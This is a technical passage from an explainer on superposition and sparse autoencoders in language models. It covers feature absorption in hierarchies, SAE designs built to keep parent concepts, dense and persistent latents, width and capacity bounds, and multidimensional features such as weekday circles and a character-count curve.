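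Word co-occurrence is also a simpler explanation for the shared component than a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026) observe in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In their fitted curve, each extra step in the hierarchy reduces a normalised measure of co-occurrence to about 29% of its previous value. They prove that if this measure is positive and falls with distance, the main directions of variation split the hierarchy from coarse to fine. In their example, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

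This pattern appears in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence alone, and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. A network can therefore learn a hierarchical arrangement without using it as a hierarchy.

These tests all examine output vectors for single tokens, but superposition theory is mostly about earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle names that span several tokens, such as the baseball player "Babe Ruth", and studies such cases in intermediate layers.

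### What nesting does to interference

If a hidden layer did use this geometry, with four levels and offsets of length 1, the "poodle" vector would be the sum of four perpendicular pieces, one each for animal, mammal, dog and poodle, and its squared length would be 4. Five such vectors from separate chains would produce the same activations as 20 features with one direction each, if those directions were the offsets. The squared lengths add up to 20 in both descriptions, so in a layer with 3,000 dimensions and random offsets, the interference would have a standard deviation of 0.08 whether one counts 5 active features or 20.

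The amount of interference depends on the read-out. "Poodle" and "beagle" share three of their four pieces, so a read-out along the full "poodle" vector gives 4 for a poodle and 3 for a beagle. A read-out along the poodle offset gives 1 and 0. Overlap between the full vectors therefore overstates the interference if later layers read the offsets.

Adding the full vector for every active feature would be wasteful, because a poodle would add the animal piece four times, the mammal piece three times and the dog piece twice. The squared values from five chains would total 150, and the interference would rise to 0.22.

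A layer could also store only the most specific features, each in an unrelated direction. Five active features would then cause interference of only 0.04. But a read-out for "dog" would have to add up the directions of all the breeds, and with 100 breeds its interference would be about 0.41. Giving "dog" its own piece slightly increases interference everywhere but makes general concepts much easier to read.

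Nesting can also break the assumption of on/off values. If a text mentions a poodle and a beagle and the layer adds both full vectors, the dog component they share has the value 2. To keep it at 1, the network has to compute an OR over the breeds.

### How an SAE loses the parent

In 2024 Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described feature absorption, in which a sparse autoencoder's latent for a general concept stops firing on special cases that have their own latents. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because another latent detects "Lily".

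Absorption follows from the pressure towards sparsity. Take perpendicular directions of length 1 for "dog" and for the poodle offset:

1. With the intended latents, a poodle text activates both, each with the value 1.
2. The SAE can instead point its poodle latent along the sum of the two directions. A value of √2 on that latent reconstructs the activations exactly, so the dog latent can stay off.
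3. The number of active latents falls from two to one, and the sum of their values from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on latent values therefore favours the change. In a TopK SAE, the change frees a place for a latent that reduces the error elsewhere.
4. The encoder only has to give the dog latent a negative weight on the poodle offset. Its read-out is then 1 for other dogs and 0 for poodles.

The "dog" latent now means "a dog, but not a poodle". If half of all texts about dogs name a breed with its own latent, the measured firing rate of "dog" will be half the true one. The "dog" and "poodle" latents also appear to exclude each other, although "poodle" implies "dog". Five complete chains of four features each can show up as 5 active latents instead of 20, so you can't tell from the number of active latents in an SAE whether ancestors are included.

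The absorbed poodle latent may be correct, since it points along the full "poodle" vector that Park and colleagues propose. The activations are the same under both descriptions, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. It would be more informative to train a classifier for "dog" on texts without poodles and then test it on poodles. If it works there, the network represents poodles and other dogs along a common direction. Showing that the network uses that direction would still require an intervention.

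### SAEs built for hierarchies

Three SAE designs try to keep the parents:

- A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activations several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain it. The first group can't rely on a poodle latent outside it, so its dog latent has to cover poodles.
- A matching pursuit SAE, the one-latent-at-a-time design described earlier, lets a child explain what its parent left over.
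- A Tree SAE assigns each child latent to a parent and lets it fire only when the parent does. Its loss also requires the parents to reconstruct the activations without their children.

Cao and colleagues compared these designs with a TopK SAE on one layer of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 24,576 latents, with 32 to 80 active at a time except in the matching pursuit design, which adjusts its own count. The Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had clearly less absorption than TopK. They also had less splitting, in which an SAE learns several narrow latents but no general one. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but had more absorption and splitting than TopK, although earlier work found that it recovers a known hierarchy in synthetic data. Choosing latents one after another from the residual was apparently not enough to recover general concepts in a real model.

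Nested latents are also hard to identify. The usual test checks whether the parent fires on nearly all the tokens where the child does. One latent in the study had no clear meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, and it passed as the parent of many unrelated latents. Another, for words such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it also fired weakly on those two words.

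Cao and colleagues therefore added a second test. They trained a linear classifier to detect when the child fires, and required the directions of the parent and child latents to both be among the five closest to the classifier's. The Tree SAE had the largest share of pairs that passed. But its structure guarantees that a child fires only when its parent does, and its loss favours the alignment that the second test measures, so the result is more informative about the SAE than about GPT-2.

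In one Tree SAE, parent and child directions had an average overlap of 0.044, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. The child latents therefore look like offsets rather than full vectors, which would overlap strongly with their parents. However, Cao and colleagues derive this near-orthogonality from the training loss, so it is little evidence for Park and colleagues' geometry. The Tree SAE also had more latents that never fired than the other designs.

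### Capacity when features are nested

None of the capacity bounds discussed so far treats nested features separately. As with mutually exclusive features, the upper bounds still hold as long as k includes ancestors, but Garg and colleagues' lower bound can fail because some combinations, such as a poodle without a dog, can't occur.

The standard way to use such restrictions in compressed sensing is to have the decoder search only the allowed supports. It then needs on the order of k + ln N dimensions, where k is the number of active features and N is the number of allowed supports. The table applies this to a million on/off features with 20 active. Its last column gives the width at which linear read-outs with random directions work on every allowed support, calculated with the same extension of Vompa's formula as before.

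| Allowed sets of 20 active features | N | k + ln N | Sufficient width for linear read-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 20 | 4 × 10¹⁰¹ | 254 | 40,500 |
| Five features and their three ancestors each | at most 8 × 10²⁷ | 84 | 13,300 |
| A connected part of a binary tree that includes the root | 7 × 10⁹ | 43 | 6,700 |
| Two blocks of ten features that always occur together | 5 × 10⁹ | 42 | 6,600 |

In the binary tree, N depends only on k as long as the tree is deep enough, so the required number of dimensions no longer grows with the number of features. A hierarchy of concepts probably has more branches and fewer levels, like the second row, which saves fewer dimensions. In real hierarchies, a concept can also have several parents, which raises the number of active features. Nava and Wyart had to choose one parent for each such entry in WordNet.

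For a single typical input, Vompa's formula still gives 3,060 dimensions, because it requires that none of the million features causes a false alarm. A network could avoid most of those checks by reading from the top down. If every feature has 32 children, four levels hold about a million features. The network would first check the 32 most general features and then only the children of those it found active. With five separate chains of active features, it would need 512 read-outs instead of a million, and the same formula gives about 1,850 dimensions. The search takes four steps in sequence, and if the network misses "animal" at the first step, it also misses "poodle".

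## Features that are active most of the time

General features are active more often than specific ones, and some are active on a large share of all inputs. For example, every token has a position in its sentence, and many tokens are nouns or verbs. A feature disturbs the read-outs of other features when it is active, so a dense feature, which is active on most inputs, disturbs them far more often than a rare one.

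### The cost of 100 dense features

If a layer has 3,000 dimensions and a million sparse features, 20 of which are active with the value 1, the interference in each read-out has a standard deviation of √(20/3,000), or about 0.08. Adding 100 dense features, also in random directions, that each have the value 1 or −1 on every input raises the sum of the squared values from 20 to 120 and the standard deviation to 0.20.

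The network could instead reserve 100 dimensions for the dense features and use the other 2,900 for the sparse ones. The dense features then cause no interference in the sparse read-outs. The sparse features have slightly fewer dimensions, which raises their interference to √(20/2,900), or about 0.083.

| Arrangement | Standard deviation of interference | False alarms per input at a threshold of 0.5 | Sufficient width by Vompa's formula |
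|---|---|---|---|
| No dense features | 0.082 | 0.0005 | 3,060 |
| 100 dense features in random directions | 0.20 | 6,200 | 18,300 |
| 100 dense features in their own dimensions | 0.083 | 0.0009 | 3,160 |

The false alarms assume normally distributed interference, and the last column uses the same allowed error (0.5) and failure probability (0.01) as before.

Only the read-outs have to avoid the dense features, so the sparse features can have directions anywhere in the layer. If the network removes the part of a random read-out vector that lies in 100 of 3,000 dimensions, the vector loses about 3% of its squared length, and the interference is again 0.083. The separation doesn't have to be perfect, since the interference rises only to about 0.10 if the remaining overlaps are 30% of their random size.

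A bias can subtract the average interference, so dense features cause errors only to the extent that their values vary. An on/off feature active on half of all inputs has a variance of 1/4, so 100 such features in random directions would raise the interference to about 0.12 instead of 0.20.

### Dense latents in Gemma 2 2B

SAEs trained on language models usually have some latents that fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied these in a public set of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents per layer. It defined a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens. In the last layer, layer 25, about 105 latents (0.6%) were dense, so at least ten of them must be active on an average token.

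Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. SAE latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can have either sign. For each latent, Sun and colleagues looked for a partner whose encoder and decoder directions were both opposite to its own. They multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, which gives 1 for a perfect pair. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a product above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

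If every dense latent had such a partner, the 105 latents would take up only about 53 dimensions. The pairs are also evidence that these features are not simply on or off, since each pair seems to represent one signed quantity.

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text in all layers |
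| Meaningful words | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Mostly early layers |
| Context binding | The idea or entity that the current passage is about | Middle layers |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model is about the next token | Mostly the last layers |
| Letters | The first letter of the next token | Dense only in the last layer |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | One pair of latents in most layers |

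The meaning of a context-binding latent varies between texts. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the activations towards one latent of a pair and let the model continue the text. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was more like earlier passages where one latent was active or those where the other was. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

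The direction may therefore store whichever topic is current. Such a feature doesn't fit superposition theory, which assumes that a direction always stands for the same property. Sun and colleagues couldn't rule out that the latents represent an abstract property that is hard to describe.

The entropy latents point partly along directions that the model's final matrix maps to nearly zero when computing next-token scores. They can still affect the prediction because the model first rescales its activations to a fixed length. A large value in one of these directions therefore shrinks the other components, which moves the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed a pair of these latents, the uncertainty fell, but it fell much less when they held the rescaling fixed.

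The share of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. Dense latents occupied similar dimensions within layers 0 to 4 and again within layers 10 to 22, but different ones in the last few layers. The six classes covered less than half of the dense latents.

### Features or training artefacts?

Dense latents are often hard to interpret, and they could result from how researchers train SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out that the usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of active latents. One latent that fires on 10% of tokens adds as much to the penalty as ten that each fire on 1%. The penalty therefore does not discourage a dense latent if it reduces the reconstruction error.

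Adding a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate removed most of the dense latents from SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B. Reconstruction error at a given sparsity rose only slightly. When latents were weighted by how often they fired, the descriptions of the remaining latents were usually somewhat more accurate than with the standard penalty.

Removing dense latents from an SAE doesn't remove a dense signal from the network. An SAE could represent a signal present on 40% of tokens with ten latents that each fire on 4% of tokens, instead of one that fires on 40%. The average number of active latents would stay the same, but the sum of the squared firing rates would fall from 0.16 to 0.016. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility. In the online discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their work on this penalty,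 a commenter objected that such splitting could take an SAE further from the model's real features, and one of the team found this plausible.

Sun and colleagues tested the artefact explanation more directly, using TopK SAEs for layer 25:

1. They trained an SAE and found the subspace that its dense latents span.
2. They set the activations to zero in that subspace and trained a new SAE on what was left.
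3. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of latents that weren't dense.

The new SAE had almost no dense latents in step 2 but still had many in step 3. This held for both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If training produced dense latents regardless of the activations, they should have reappeared in other directions in step 2. So their cause lies in a particular part of the activations.

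However, that part does not necessarily contain dense features. Many sparse features crowded into a few dimensions could also produce latents that fire often, and step 2 would remove those features too. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind. The comparison matched the number of latents but may not have matched the amount of variance removed. Layer 25 is also unusual, because dense latents are more common there and about a fifth of them are letter latents.

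Mixtures may also come from a wrong sparsity setting. In the larger synthetic experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, setting L0 too low did the most damage to latents for frequent features. But a wrong setting can't easily explain the principal-component pair, which Sun and colleagues found in layer 12 at every L0 and SAE size they tried.

Some individual dense latents have clear meanings. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Six had plausible interpretations, many involving grammar or punctuation. With so many features available, one might have expected training to split these dense ones into sparser parts. The ten didn't form opposite pairs, so the pairing may be specific to methods that reconstruct activations.

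For features that are active most of the time, dimensions are easier to count than individual features. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that SAEs with different random seeds found the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Latents that fire rarely can behave the same way. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. The latents that almost never reappeared in other runs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, but together they occupied similar subspaces in every run. In a synthetic test, SAEs correctly recovered a low-dimensional subspace without recovering the individual features in it.

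### Features that last for a whole document

A feature such as "this text is in French" is persistent but not dense, because it can stay active for thousands of tokens and still be rare across all texts. A feature for meaningful words is dense but switches on and off from one token to the next. Features for language, topic and style are persistent, and those active on a given token count towards k, the number of active features.

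The evidence that activations carry persistent information is strong. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) approximated each token's activation vector as a weighted sum of the vectors before it. With 500 earlier tokens, the sum explained up to 80% of the variance. Some of this is automatic, because 500 vectors can span 500 dimensions. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, they would explain about 22% of a random vector's variance.

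Lubana and colleagues also found that the activations' intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways they can vary, rose steadily with position in the text. If this reflects more active features, a cap on their number that holds near the start of a document could fail later. Most SAEs assume the same sparsity at every position.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured persistence for individual latents in Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model. They recorded how much the read-out along a latent's direction rose when the latent fired, and how much of that increase remained a given number of tokens later. The increase faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents, so persistence depends partly on the document as a whole. A document about dogs will mention dogs repeatedly, so a read-out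 that remains raised doesn't prove that a single feature stayed on. The raised read-out disturbs other read-outs in either case.

They then built an SAE in which each latent carries over part of its previous value:

new state = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × current activation.

Each latent has its own learned λ between 0 and 0.999. At 0.99, half of the state remains after 69 tokens. Most latents learned low values, and a small minority learned high ones. A classifier using the slowest latents, those with the highest λ, identified the current subject of a text almost as well as one using latents chosen with subject labels. Slow latents also retained information about a malicious instruction in an agent's input up to 350 tokens later, when the signal in fast latents and ordinary SAEs had fallen towards chance.

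This design allows latents to have different timescales without fixing in advance which are slow. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead trains a chosen group of latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens, so smoothness in that group is weaker evidence about the network.

Averaging over tokens also brings out persistent features. A feature with the value 1 throughout a 200-token message keeps that value in the average, while one with the value 1 on only a single token shrinks to 0.005. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs trained on such averages from the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. When the assistant gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the most active latent in the averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, while an ordinary SAE's top latents were about digits and arithmetic. A language model chose the averaged latents as the better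 full description of a message 77% of the time, but the ordinary latents were better for telling messages apart.

### Errors that repeat from token to token

If a feature keeps the same value throughout a document, so does the interference it causes. In the earlier example, the 100 dense features with random directions might have values that stay fixed within a document but differ between documents, while the 20 sparse features change with every token. The fixed part of the interference would then have a standard deviation of 0.18 and the changing part 0.08, which combine to 0.20.

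Averaging a read-out over 100 tokens reduces the changing part of the interference to 0.008 but leaves the fixed part at 0.18. If all the interference changed independently from token to token, the total would fall to 0.02. Because of the fixed part, about 3,100 of a million inactive features would falsely appear active on more than half of the document's tokens. A later layer could easily respond to them as if they were real features of the text.

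A bias can't correct these errors, because they differ between documents. The network would have to subtract an amount that depends on the current values of the dense features. Removing the dense dimensions from the read-out subtracts that amount.

Persistence also changes what a failure probability means for a document. If every token has a 1% chance of an error and the errors are independent, almost every document of 1,000 tokens contains at least one. If errors last for the whole document, only one document in a hundred is affected, but it has the error at every token.

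There is some evidence that SAEs make repeated errors across tokens. Luo and colleagues used the latents that fired on earlier tokens to predict what an ordinary SAE failed to reconstruct on later ones. This reduced the error in real documents, but not when the earlier latents came from shuffled documents. Most of the fitted weights were positive, which suggests that features were still present after their latents had stopped firing. Their SAEs allowed only about 20 active latents, a tenth of the number that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for Gemma 2 2B, so this tight limit may have caused much of the effect. Reconstruction errors are also not the same as interference in the network's own read-outs.

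### A width budget with two parts

If the network keeps dense features separate, Vompa's formula applies only to the sparse ones:

d ≥ D + (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

D is the number of dimensions the dense features occupy, and k and m now count only sparse features. D can be smaller than the number of dense features if those features aren't independent, or larger if one of them occupies several dimensions, as position would if it followed a curve.

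Persistent features that are rare overall, such as particular topics, are too numerous to have a dimension each, but they can share a block of dimensions. Suppose 5 of the 20 active features are persistent and come from a list of 10,000. By the same formula, they need about 580 dimensions and the other 15 need about 2,290. The total of about 2,870 is slightly less than the 3,060 needed for all 20 together, and errors from the persistent features no longer affect the other read-outs.

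There is better evidence that a dense subspace exists than that the network keeps it separate from the rest. The dense subspaces in layers 10 to 22 of Gemma 2 2B are similar, which would make it easy for later layers to avoid those dimensions. The clearest sign that the network does this comes from the entropy latents, which make up about 40% of the dense latents in layer 25, because the final matrix nearly ignores some of the directions they use. However, to count a latent as an entropy latent, Sun and colleagues required only that at least a fifth of its encoder vector's length lie in those directions, compared with about 7% for a random vector.

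Separating dense features also doesn't make Gemma 2 2B wide enough for the theory. With 200 of 32,768 features active, the earlier estimate was 25,000 dimensions, and the model has 2,304. If 105 of the 32,768 features are dense and form opposite pairs, at most about 52 of them are active at once, because the two members of a pair are never active together. That leaves about 148 active sparse features. Even if each dense feature gets its own dimension, the network would need about 18,600 dimensions in total, eight times the width of the layer. Separation would help more if dense features have larger values than sparse ones.

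## Features that need more than one dimension

In the sparse Boolean feature model, each feature has one direction. This doesn't work well for the day of the week, because a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two adjacent days at opposite ends. A network can instead arrange the seven days around a circle in a plane. The circle is one feature with two dimensions, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may represent it as many on/off features.

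### When is a feature irreducible?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define an r-dimensional feature as a function that assigns r numbers to some of the inputs. The feature is active on those inputs. Any two ordinary features could be combined into a two-dimensional one this way, so the definition needs a further condition. They call a feature f reducible if some choice of axes splits its numbers into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

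- **Separable:** a and b are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- **Mixture:** on a share w of the inputs b is fixed at 0, and the remaining inputs don't overlap with these, so p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where δ(b) means that b is exactly 0. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if neither split is possible. Real data rarely meets such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index, S(f) = min I(a; b), is the least that a can reveal about b under any choice of axes, measured as mutual information. The mixture index is

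M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]),

the largest share of active inputs that fit in a thin band around a line (or, in higher dimensions, a plane). The maximum is over the band's direction v and offset c, and ε sets its width. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. For points spread evenly around a circle, M is about 22% when ε is 0.1.

Seven exact points on a circle would not meet the strict definition, because a line through any two of them contains 2/7 of the inputs. The weekday circle is therefore a better example if the network also uses the space between the days.

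### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions, reconstructing activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. They sorted about 25,000 latents from GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups. Three groups formed circles, one with the weekdays in order, one with the months, and one with the years of the 20th century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combination of the two scores. The researchers also found circles for weekdays and months in the open model Mistral 7B.

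To see whether the models use these circles, the researchers gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

They then changed the circle directly in Mistral and Llama:

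1. They fitted a linear map from the activations at the word "Monday" (or another day) to a point on a circle.
2. They moved that point to the position of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.
3. They measured how far the model's scores shifted towards the answer for the new day.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation. The circle is therefore enough to set the day the model starts from. The experiment doesn't rule out a second copy of the day elsewhere in the activation, because step 2 would have erased it. When the researchers also moved the point towards or away from the centre, the results implied that the angle determines which day Mistral uses.

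In interventions, the circle from the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task, and it transferred better between layers. When applied in layer 6, the SAE's circle from layer 8 still had a useful effect, but the circle fitted in layer 8 did not. This makes it less likely that the experimenters imposed the circle by looking for one. The interventions are also stronger evidence than the shape alone, because word correlations can produce the same shape.

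In the published answers, 30 of Mistral's 37 mistakes were exactly one day or month early, as if it had rotated slightly too little. But 18 of Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers were "Tuesday" or "Thursday", which doesn't fit a small error in angle.

In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, and "winter" lies between December and January. This is evidence for a continuous feature, although nobody has shown that the model calculates with these intermediate positions.

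### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a feature with many more values: the number of characters in the current line. A language model needs this count to predict where lines will break in text with a fixed line width. It has to work the count out because it receives tokens rather than characters. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts the breaks well for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

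Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. A linear function of the activations after layer 1 still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a linear fit can be very accurate even when a feature doesn't lie along a single direction.

Removing these six dimensions made Haiku's predictions much worse, mainly where a line break came next. Changing the position along the curve within those dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line.

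An attention head compares this curve with another curve for the line width. Attention heads look back at earlier tokens and give most weight to those whose vectors have the largest inner product with the current token's vector, after each has passed through a learned matrix. A simplified version with two circles shows how this can detect the end of a line:

1. Place each count i and each line width w at angles 2πi/N and 2πw/N on circles with N positions. Their inner product is cos(2π(w − i)/N), which is largest when they are equal.
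2. Rotate the count by s positions. The inner product becomes cos(2π(w − i − s)/N), which is largest when s characters remain.
3. The same rotation works for every line width. If count and width were single numbers along a line, their product would simply grow with both.

In Haiku, the cosine between matching count and width vectors was at most about 0.25 before the head applied its matrices and close to 1 afterward. One head responded similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined output of several heads with different offsets distinguished the two. The rotation replaces the gates that a network with on/off features could use to detect that five characters remain, which would be an AND for each width, such as "count is 35 AND width is 40", followed by an OR over the results.

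### Why use six dimensions?

Interference limits how precisely a network can read a position on a circle. In the earlier example with 3,000 dimensions and 20 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.08. On a circle of radius 1, this moves the angle by about 1.3% of a turn. The network would confuse a weekday with its neighbour only if the error exceeded 7% of a turn, and a month only if it exceeded 4%, so mistakes are rare. But for 150 character counts the limit is 0.33%, and about 80% of the readings would be wrong.

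More dimensions let the curve twist, which makes it longer and moves neighbouring counts further apart. Six dimensions, for example, can hold three circles. If the count goes once around the first, twice around the second and three times around the third, and each count's vector still has length 1, neighbouring counts are 2.2 times as far apart as on one circle. A linear map can still shift every count by the same amount. Gurnee and colleagues found that a curve built from such waves captures almost as much of the variation in Haiku's count as any six-dimensional description.

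The twisting also creates interference between counts. The directions for nearby counts have positive overlaps, those for more distant counts have negative overlaps, and those for counts even further apart have positive overlaps again. Most capacity proofs require directions that are random or nearly perpendicular, and these directions are neither.

### One curve or ten on/off features?

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the count through discrete latents. In an SAE variant with 10 million latents, ten responded to overlapping ranges of counts, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Two were usually active at once, and their relative values showed where the count lay between them. The ten latents alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks. One can therefore describe the same activations as either one curved feature or a family of discrete features.

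The precision of the character count doesn't show which description is better. Ten overlapping ranges have 20 endpoints, so even on/off latents could divide 150 counts into about 20 groups. Guessing the middle of the right group would give a typical error of about 2 characters, compared with 5 for classifiers trained on Haiku's activations. A more direct test would set the ten latents to 0 or 1 and check whether Haiku still breaks lines in the right places.

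Another useful test is whether SAEs of different sizes find the same latents. If the ranges are an arbitrary way to cut up a curve, larger SAEs should cut it more finely. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges in dictionaries of three sizes, perhaps because the start of the line gives the first range a natural starting point. Some latents split, but according to line width. These results support the discrete description, although they don't show that later layers treat the latents as on/off.

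The network's computation supports describing the counts as a curve, because one matrix shifts every count by the same amount. If the counts were a list of on/off features, we would need a separate explanation for why the weights between all the pairs follow this pattern. Still, an idealised curve can leave out something the model needs. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a model fine-tuned to match an ideal helix had a line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for one fine-tuned on line breaking.

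### How many on/off features replace a circle?

If n on/off features divide a circle into equal arcs, they locate a point to within 1/n of a turn. Locating it to within 1% of a turn therefore takes 100 features, while the circle itself takes only two dimensions. If a feature has r coordinates that vary independently, the arcs become cells, and a precision of 1% in every coordinate takes 100ʳ on/off features, or a million for r = 3.

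The exponent depends on how many values can vary independently, not on how many dimensions the curve occupies. Haiku's count is a single value, even though its curve occupies six dimensions, so giving every count its own tile would take at most 150 tiles.

The power law also assumes that each on/off feature covers a single region. Without that assumption, seven features could label 100 arcs by acting as binary digits, but each feature would be dense, active on about half of the positions and in many separate regions.

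Tiling therefore inflates m, the number of features, without raising k much, because only one or two tiles are active at a time. A thousand circles with 100 tiles each could account for an SAE with 100,000 latents. Most capacity bounds grow with log m, so tiling affects width much less than it affects m.

### Width for features with several dimensions

Overlap is harder to limit between subspaces than between single directions, because every direction in one subspace must be nearly perpendicular to every direction in the other. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of such r-dimensional subspaces can still grow exponentially with d. Their construction reduces the exponent by a factor of r², while their upper bound only replaces d with d − r. The true maximum may be close to the upper bound, since the largest overlap between two random r-dimensional subspaces is only about 2√(r/d).

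Compressed sensing has a more useful bound for counting active features. It groups the numbers to be recovered into blocks and assumes that only a few blocks are active. As Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008) show in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, recovering k active blocks out of m, each with r dimensions, takes on the order of

kr + k log(m/k)

measurements, which here are the dimensions of the layer. The first term pays for the values within the active blocks, and the second for finding out which blocks are active. Treating every coordinate as a separate feature would instead take order kr log(m/k), because the decoder would have to find each coordinate separately. With r = 1, this is the earlier bound for one-dimensional features.

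With a million features (m), 20 of them active (k), k ln(m/k) is about 216. The table compares three ways of counting, ignoring constants. The last column replaces each feature with tiles that have a precision of 10% in every coordinate.

| Dimensions per feature | Blocks: kr + k ln(m/k) | Separate coordinates: kr ln(m/k) | Tiles per feature | Tiles: k ln(10ʳm/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236 | 216 | 10 | 262 |
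| 2 | 256 | 433 | 100 | 309 |
| 3 | 276 | 649 | 1,000 | 355 |
| 6 | 336 | 1,298 | 1,000,000 | 493 |

Even a million tiles per feature require less than 1.5 times the width that blocks do, because the logarithm turns a power of r into a multiple of r. But the constants matter. *Compressive Sensing of Analog Signals Using Discrete Prolate Spheroidal Sequences* (2011) gives a version in which r is multiplied by log(42/t), where t is the allowed distortion of squared lengths. With t = 0.5, the values require more width than finding the active blocks does once features have three or more dimensions.

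These bounds need a decoder that searches for the active blocks. *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008) does this by minimising the sum of the blocks' lengths and proves that the method tolerates noise. A linear read-out can't do this search, but Vompa's formula for typical inputs still applies if every active feature has length 1. Reading all six coordinates of a million features to within 0.5 then takes about 3,340 dimensions, compared with 3,060 for one coordinate each.

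Linear read-outs need many more dimensions to be precise. With two coordinates per feature, reading each to within 0.1 takes about 79,000 dimensions by the same formula. If each feature is instead replaced by 100 tiles, each with its own random direction, the formula gives only 3,800 dimensions for similar precision, because each read-out only has to distinguish on from off. So placing a rare feature on a smooth curve doesn't save width if later layers need its exact value.

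The curve makes more sense for Haiku's character count, which is active throughout a line-wrapped text. A dense feature benefits from having its own dimensions, and using six leaves far more for other features than using 150. The curve also makes the rotation possible.

### SAEs can spend their latents on one curve

An SAE can reconstruct any point in a plane with four latents, one for each direction along two axes, but it usually needs two of them active at once. With more latents, it can point one close to every part of a circle and use fewer at a time. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that adding latents in this way kept reducing the training loss for dozens of latents. A large SAE might therefore use its extra latents to divide common curves more finely instead of learning rare features.

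They model the choice as an allocation problem. The feature of rank i has a firing rate pᵢ proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and giving it n latents reduces its loss to n^(−β). One more latent then lowers the total loss by an amount proportional to pᵢ/n^(1+β). In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, so the number of latents for feature i is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the share of latents that find new features falls towards zero as N grows. Even one curved feature can leave an SAE with far fewer features than latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

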